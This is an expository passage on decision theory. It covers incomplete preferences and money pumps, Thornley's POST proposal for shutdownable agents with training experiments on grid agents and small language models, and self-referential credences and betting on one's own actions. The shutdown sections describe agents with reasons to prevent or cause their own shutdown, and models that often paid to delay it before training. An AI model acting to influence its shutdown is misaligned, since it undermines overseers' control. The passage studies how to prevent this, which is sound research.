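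An agent with cyclic preferences can also escape its money pump by making a plan and sticking to it. But as Gustafsson notes, it must then at some point choose an option it likes less than another available one. Thornley replies that an agent with incomplete preferences needs the plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Gustafsson's principle is also weaker as a prediction about machines than as a standard of rationality, since an engineer can give a machine a memory whether or not consulting that memory is rational.

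### Replies to Thornley

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that nobody can exploit a rock either, because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something that steers the future effectively and avoids inferior outcomes without maximising expected utility. He also insisted that an agent does badly if it turns down free money, even if nobody takes money from it.

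Thornley gives an example of how his agent differs from a utility maximiser. The agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for a slightly improved B. A utility maximiser that made the first two trades would have to be indifferent between A and B, so it would accept the third. Thornley's agent is permitted to refuse because it has no preference between A and the improved B.

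A harder case for Thornley is an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. It may choose C over A, pay a cent to exchange C for B, and pay another to exchange B for A. It ends up with A, but two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent who foresaw the offers would have chosen A immediately. But he conceded that foresight is a doubtful assumption when predicting how advanced AI systems will behave, and that they may therefore have transitive preferences. His argument that the Caprice Rule never conflicts with a preference also relies on foresight.

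### Planning without completing

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) states Thornley's position formally. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his decision rule, the agent compares whole plans, discards any that it likes less than another available plan, and follows any of the rest. While following a plan, it must not switch to one that it would have discarded earlier. He proves that this rule makes an agent invulnerable even when chance affects what happens.

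Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows it will be offered a swap to anchovy, then a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. A committee that vetoes swaps one at a time refuses the first offer and keeps the mushroom. Petersen's agent compares three plans, which end with mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni. It discards the plan to keep mushroom because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and it may follow either of the other two. It therefore avoids keeping mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, without acquiring a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

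The two sides differ partly over what having no preference means. Wentworth's committee refuses to trade in either direction, while Petersen's agent may accept a trade in either direction. The contract argument shows that refusing such trades without planning ahead leaves an agent worse off, but not that an agent who plans ahead needs a utility function.

Petersen also asks whether an agent that follows the rule for long enough would end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. He argues that it would not if it knows which options may arise. If it meets options it had never thought of, it may lose some of its freedom to choose, but he proves a limit on this loss. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same class. Then the number of options it can choose freely between is always at least the number of classes.

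Wentworth, commenting on the post, doubts that this is the right test. He argues that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replies that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. If the agent chooses B over A and an improved A, it might choose the improved A next time. A hungry and thirsty mule may choose arbitrarily between hay and water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers what it's walking towards.

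### Why the dispute matters for shutting down AI systems

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their post in response to Thornley's proposal in an AI alignment prize entry that incomplete preferences could stop an AI system from resisting shutdown. A useful agent has to prefer some results to others, such as a task done well to one done badly. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be indifferent between shutdown and each of these results. Either it prefers a good result to shutdown, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown, or it prefers shutdown to a bad result, which gives it a reason to cause shutdown.

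An agent with neither reason must have no preference between shutdown and either result. Its preferences are therefore strongly incomplete, and Wentworth and Lorell expect an agent with such preferences to gain by completing them. If they are right, an agent that can change its own preferences would have a reason to fill the gap in them that keeps it safe. Wentworth gives the example of a committee in which one member wants the shutdown button pressed and another doesn't. They might agree to have it pressed only in situations where that is especially valuable to the first, and the system would then interfere with its own button. Petersen agrees that such deals are the main obstacle to building the agent out of competing parts, but he points out that a single agent can have incomplete preferences without containing any parts.

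Thornley's current version is the POST-Agents Proposal, short for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues take this to mean that the agent chooses at random between lengths. Thornley proved in 2025 that POST, together with other conditions, implies that the agent never gives anything up to change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown.

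In one test of this principle, a language model has to draft a speech for a mayor, and graders will score it from 0 to 10. The model can spend some of its time making a later shutdown more likely, but this lowers the quality of the speech.

| | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
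| Spend time to change them | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score spends the time, but one that follows Thornley's principle doesn't, because doing so would lower its score by a point no matter when shutdown came.

To train agents to choose in this way, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent collects coins on a small grid, where it can press a button to delay shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for a coin is its value, as a fraction of the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the chosen length, multiplied by

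λᵃ⁻⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ᐟᵏ.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier in the third round is 0.9 for a length the agent has chosen twice and about 1.11 for one it has never chosen. Like Sleeping Beauty, the agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate deliberately. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as it can in the time it gets.

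The 2024 experiments used simple agents on a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. The networks chose fairly randomly between lengths, scoring about 0.75 on a scale where 1 is an even split. On average, they collected 74 per cent of the coin value available for the length they chose. Two kinds of network trained with an ordinary reward collected 67 and 64 per cent.

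A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds tests of two small language models on questions like the one about the mayor's speech. Training cut the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, each model was more likely to pay than not on more than half of the questions, and afterwards on almost none. The training questions involved no uncertainty about when shutdown would come, so the training generalized to a new kind of choice. But the theory requires a probability of zero, and the models only picked answers from a list, so the results don't yet show how a more capable system with real control over its own shutdown would behave.

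Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents of this kind carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Suppose an agent on a grid can press a button that gives it time to reach a second coin. An ordinary agent always presses it, but an agent trained in Thornley's way presses it only half the time, however valuable the second coin is. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same episode length. Thornley answers that outside such games, most actions leave some chance of both an early and a late shutdown. The agent then works roughly as a person would if they were certain they couldn't affect when they die. It can still be useful, although in the speech example it loses half a point of expected score.

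Thorstad also questions whether the gap is necessary. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about what people want may comply even if its preferences are complete. Thornley thinks it is too hard to make sure an agent cares about this. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, and requires preferences about shutdown and about everything else to be independent of each other.

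## What if the outcome depends on the agent's own credence or choice?

People can also bet on an agent's internal state. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence. Since she can't fake a lack of confidence, she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts this example from Hilary Greaves. It has the same structure as the self-referential claim "my credence in this claim is below 0.5". *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* argues against dismissing that claim as a trick of language. Alice's case supports the argument, since nothing in it refers to itself and she still needs an opinion about her promotion.

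### Every credence loses

Suppose Alice will get a promotion if her credence x that she will get it is below 0.5, and won't get it otherwise. She is willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if she is promoted, at a price of x, and a bookmaker knows x. If x is below 0.5, he buys the bet from her and she has to pay him 1, so she loses more than 0.50. If x is 0.5 or more, he sells her the bet and it pays nothing, so she loses at least 0.50.

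The converse of the Dutch-book theorem doesn't rule this out, even if Alice's prices obey the laws of probability, because premise (d), that the price doesn't affect the state, fails here. At a price of 0.50, her gains average to zero if "promoted" and "not promoted" have equal weight. But with a credence of 0.50 she is certain not to get the promotion, so only one of those states can occur.

When an agent's credence in a claim decides whether the claim is true, a credence of 1 is safe only if it makes the claim true, a credence of 0 is safe only if it makes the claim false, and no other credence is safe. A credence of 1 makes Alice's claim false and a credence of 0 makes it true, so she has no safe credence. The claim "my credence in this claim is at least 0.5" is true at a credence of 1 and false at 0, so both are safe.

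Alice has a problem even without a bookmaker. Suppose she always knows her own credences and they obey the laws of probability. If her credence in the promotion is below 0.5, she is certain of that, and therefore certain that she will get the promotion, so her credence should be 1. If it is 0.5 or more, she is certain that she won't get the promotion, so her credence should be 0.

### Caie's answer and Campbell-Moore's reply

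In a 2013 paper, Michael Caie argued that someone in this position should judge credences by how well they do in the state they bring about. Alice's loss on a bet about the promotion is smallest, at 0.50, when her credence in getting it is 0.5. She then won't get the promotion, so she loses nothing by having a credence of 1 in "no promotion". Caie concluded that she does better with these two credences, which add up to 1.5, than with any that obey the laws of probability.

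The table shows how much a bookmaker can be sure of winning from her with a stake of 1 on each bet. In the last column, he takes the same side of both bets.

| Alice's credences in promotion and no promotion | Bet on promotion | Bet on no promotion | Both bets, same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Catrin Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 and developed the reply in her thesis. She proves that no credences minimise all three losses at once, so Caie's rule gives an answer only if it ignores some bets. Even if the rule considers only single bets, the answer depends on how their losses are combined. Caie's credences have the lower average loss, 0.25 against 0.50, but both pairs of credences have the same largest loss, 0.50.

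Campbell-Moore also shows that the rule has other strange results. It recommends a credence of 0.5 in "my credence in this claim is at most 0.5". That credence makes the claim true, so the agent is only half confident of a true claim about its own credence. This undermines another of Caie's arguments, that the laws of probability conflict with knowing one's own credences, because his rule conflicts with such knowledge too. The rule can also recommend different credences for two obviously equivalent sentences.

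Caie applied the same rule to accuracy, measured by squared error, and it again gives Alice credences of 0.5 and 1. But the betting and accuracy versions can give different results. Campbell-Moore's example is a claim that is true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and the credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Credences of 0.5 in the claim and 0 in its negation have a smaller average betting loss than credences of 0.6 and 0.2 (0.25 against 0.30), but a larger average squared error (0.125 against 0.10).

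Campbell-Moore herself proposes that Alice should not bet at her credences. If Alice has a credence of 0.3 and knows it, she can work out that she will get the promotion, so she should pay up to 1 for a bet on it. With a credence of 0.7, she should pay nothing. She then never loses, because the outcome depends on her credence and she sets her price by predicting that outcome. If she changed her credence to match the price, the outcome would change and she would need a new price, so Campbell-Moore suggests that she may have to accept a mismatch between the two.

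Caie keeps the rule that price equals credence, accepts that premise (d) fails, and so gives up the laws of probability. Campbell-Moore gives up that rule instead, so premise (d) holds again for the prices. Her proposal protects the agent from the bookmaker, but it is less satisfying as an account of belief. If Alice can work out that she will get the promotion and will bet accordingly, it is hard to see in what sense she is only 30 per cent confident of it.

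Campbell-Moore's treatment of accuracy suggests that Alice could avoid the problem by having a set of credences instead of one. Someone with a credence of 0 in the promotion would judge 1 to be the most accurate credence, and someone with a credence of 1 would judge it to be 0. The set containing both is therefore acceptable by its own standard, although neither credence is on its own. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment. If that means having no price for the claim, it gives up premise (b), that every event in question has a price, and the bookmaker has nothing to trade.

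### Stable credences

Confidence usually affects results more gradually than it does for Alice. Suppose a tennis player trains less the more confident she is, so that with a credence of x in winning her next match, her chance of winning is

f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x.

With a credence of 0.7, her chance is only 0.38. A bookmaker who knows this can sell her a bet on herself for 0.70 and gain 0.32 on average. With a credence of 0.3, her chance is 0.62, and he gains the same amount on average by buying the bet from her. As in the referee's game with the biased coin, neither gain is guaranteed. His advantage disappears only if f(x) = x, which here means x = 0.5. A credence with this property is stable, because someone who adopts it and works out its effects has no reason to change it.

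If the player starts at 0.7 and keeps replacing her credence with the chance that results from it, she goes to 0.38, then 0.57, then 0.46, and approaches 0.5. This method fails in Greaves's original version of the promotion case, where the chance of promotion is 1 minus the credence. Someone who starts at 0.7 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, even though 0.5 is stable.

A continuous f always has a stable credence. At x = 0, f(x) is at least x, and at x = 1 it is at most x, so its graph must meet the line y = x somewhere from 0 to 1. Alice's f is 1 for credences below 0.5 and 0 for all others, so its graph jumps from above the line to below it without meeting it.

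A stable credence isn't always the most accurate one to adopt. Suppose confidence helps another player, whose chance of winning is 0.2 + 0.6x when her credence that she will win is x. Her only stable credence is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If she were certain of defeat, her chance of winning would fall to 0.2, but her expected squared error would fall to 0.20. Under a rule like Caie's, which judges credences by their accuracy after adoption, she should be certain of defeat or, equally, of victory. But she would then know that her credence didn't match her chance of winning, and if she were certain of defeat, she would be willing to give a bookmaker a bet that pays if she wins for free. This seems a good reason to prefer stability.

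### Imprecise access

Alice would have a stable credence if her boss couldn't read her perfectly. Suppose his estimate of her credence is off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and he promotes her if the estimate is below 0.5. Her chance of promotion is 1 for credences up to 0.45 and 0 from 0.55 upwards. In between it is

f(x) = (0.55 − x)/0.10,

which equals x at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the stable credence would be about 0.77. However small the error, f is continuous and a stable credence exists, and it gets closer to the threshold as the error shrinks.

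Things are different if the boss can measure Alice's credence exactly but she can't. Suppose she aims for a credence of 0.5 and ends up somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55, but can't tell where. As far as she knows, her credence is equally likely to be above or below 0.5, so 0.5 is the right credence to aim for. At a price of 0.50, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does breaks even on average. One who could measure her credence exactly would win every time, but only by using information she lacks. Similarly, a logical inductor's prices for sentences like "today's price for this sentence is below 0.5" approach 0.5, because its traders can respond to a price only with limited precision.

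Some philosophers argue that a rational person must mostly know their own beliefs, since ignorance of them would lead to sure losses. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, replies that even gross ignorance need not lead to sure losses if the person connects their beliefs about the world and their beliefs about those beliefs in the right way. If Roush is right, Alice's imprecise access to her credence is not in itself irrational.

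### Betting on one's own actions

An agent has even more control over a bet on what it will do. Suppose someone is deciding whether to go for a walk, and staying home is worth 0.30 more to them than walking. A bookmaker can offer them a bet that pays 1 if they walk, or one that pays 1 if they stay.

| Value to the person, including any bets | Walks | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 0.30 |
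| Bet on walking, bought at 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Bet on staying, bought at 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
| Both bets | −0.50 | −0.20 |

Without a bet, the person stays at home. If the bookmaker offers only the bet on walking, they buy it and go for a walk, because 0.40 is better than 0.30. If he offers only the bet on staying, they buy that and stay. Once they have bought the bet on walking, however, they intend to walk, so they refuse the bet on staying. Each bet changes their reasons for acting and therefore the value of the other bet. Someone who took the prices for credences would wrongly see a Dutch book, since the two bets together cost 1.50 and pay 1.

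Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi used this feature of bets on acts to argue that people deliberating about an act have no credence in whether they will do it. Levi's slogan for the thesis is that deliberation crowds out prediction. According to Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, the argument is that willingness to bet on an act depends on the net gain from the bet and on how good the act is without the bet, not on the odds. In the example, the person accepts any bet on walking that would win them more than 0.30. They will pay up to 0.70 for a bet that pays 1, which looks like a credence of 0.70 in walking. But they will pay up to 2.70 for a bet that pays 3, which looks like a credence of 0.90, and nothing for a bet that pays 0.30.

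Small stakes, de Finetti's usual remedy, don't solve the problem. If the person clearly prefers to stay at home, a tiny bet won't change their mind, so their price for a tiny bet on walking is 0, which only reflects their decision. If they like both options equally, even a tiny bet determines their choice, so they will buy a bet on either option at any price below its payoff.

The other argument for the thesis is that credences in one's options are useless for choosing between them. In the table, the person compares the value of walking with the value of staying, without using the probability of doing either. Levi rests his case on this argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He and Spohn claim that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation, and he denies that either of them ever claimed that betting rates for one's options lead to contradiction without further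 assumptions.

Rabinowicz points out that the betting argument assumes a conceptual link between subjective probabilities and betting rates, and suggests that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. The earlier case of the ice-cream seller supports him, because she had a credence about rain even though her betting price was a poor guide to it. Similarly, a thermometer that warms a small cup of water gives a false reading, but the water had a temperature before it was measured. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the argument that credences in one's own options are useless, and suggests many roles for them. For instance, someone still deciding whether to go to a dinner party may want to tell the host how likely they are to come.

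James Joyce also defends such credences, but he thinks they differ from ordinary predictions. If a person is free to choose, their confidence that they will walk tends to make them walk, so they need not base it on how often they have walked before. Credences of 0 and 1 are both stable, and the person settles on one of them by deciding. This concedes a good deal to Levi, because a credence that merely follows a decision can't help anyone make that decision. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, find a valid core in Levi's thesis and attribute some of the disagreement to terminology, including the meaning of "credence".

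*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that no one else can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. For example, if someone determined to defy any forecast they hear walks whenever the announced probability of a walk is below 0.5 and stays at home otherwise, no announcement can be right, for the same reason that Alice has no stable credence.

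People can still predict their own behaviour from evidence. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), you volunteer for an experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts. They tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. You expect to walk because of what they told you, whereas someone who decides to walk expects it because of their reasons for going. A bet on your walk would work like a bet on the weather, because buying it would not affect what the chip made you do. You would pay almost 1 for the bet if you trusted the scientists completely, and less if you thought the chip might fail.
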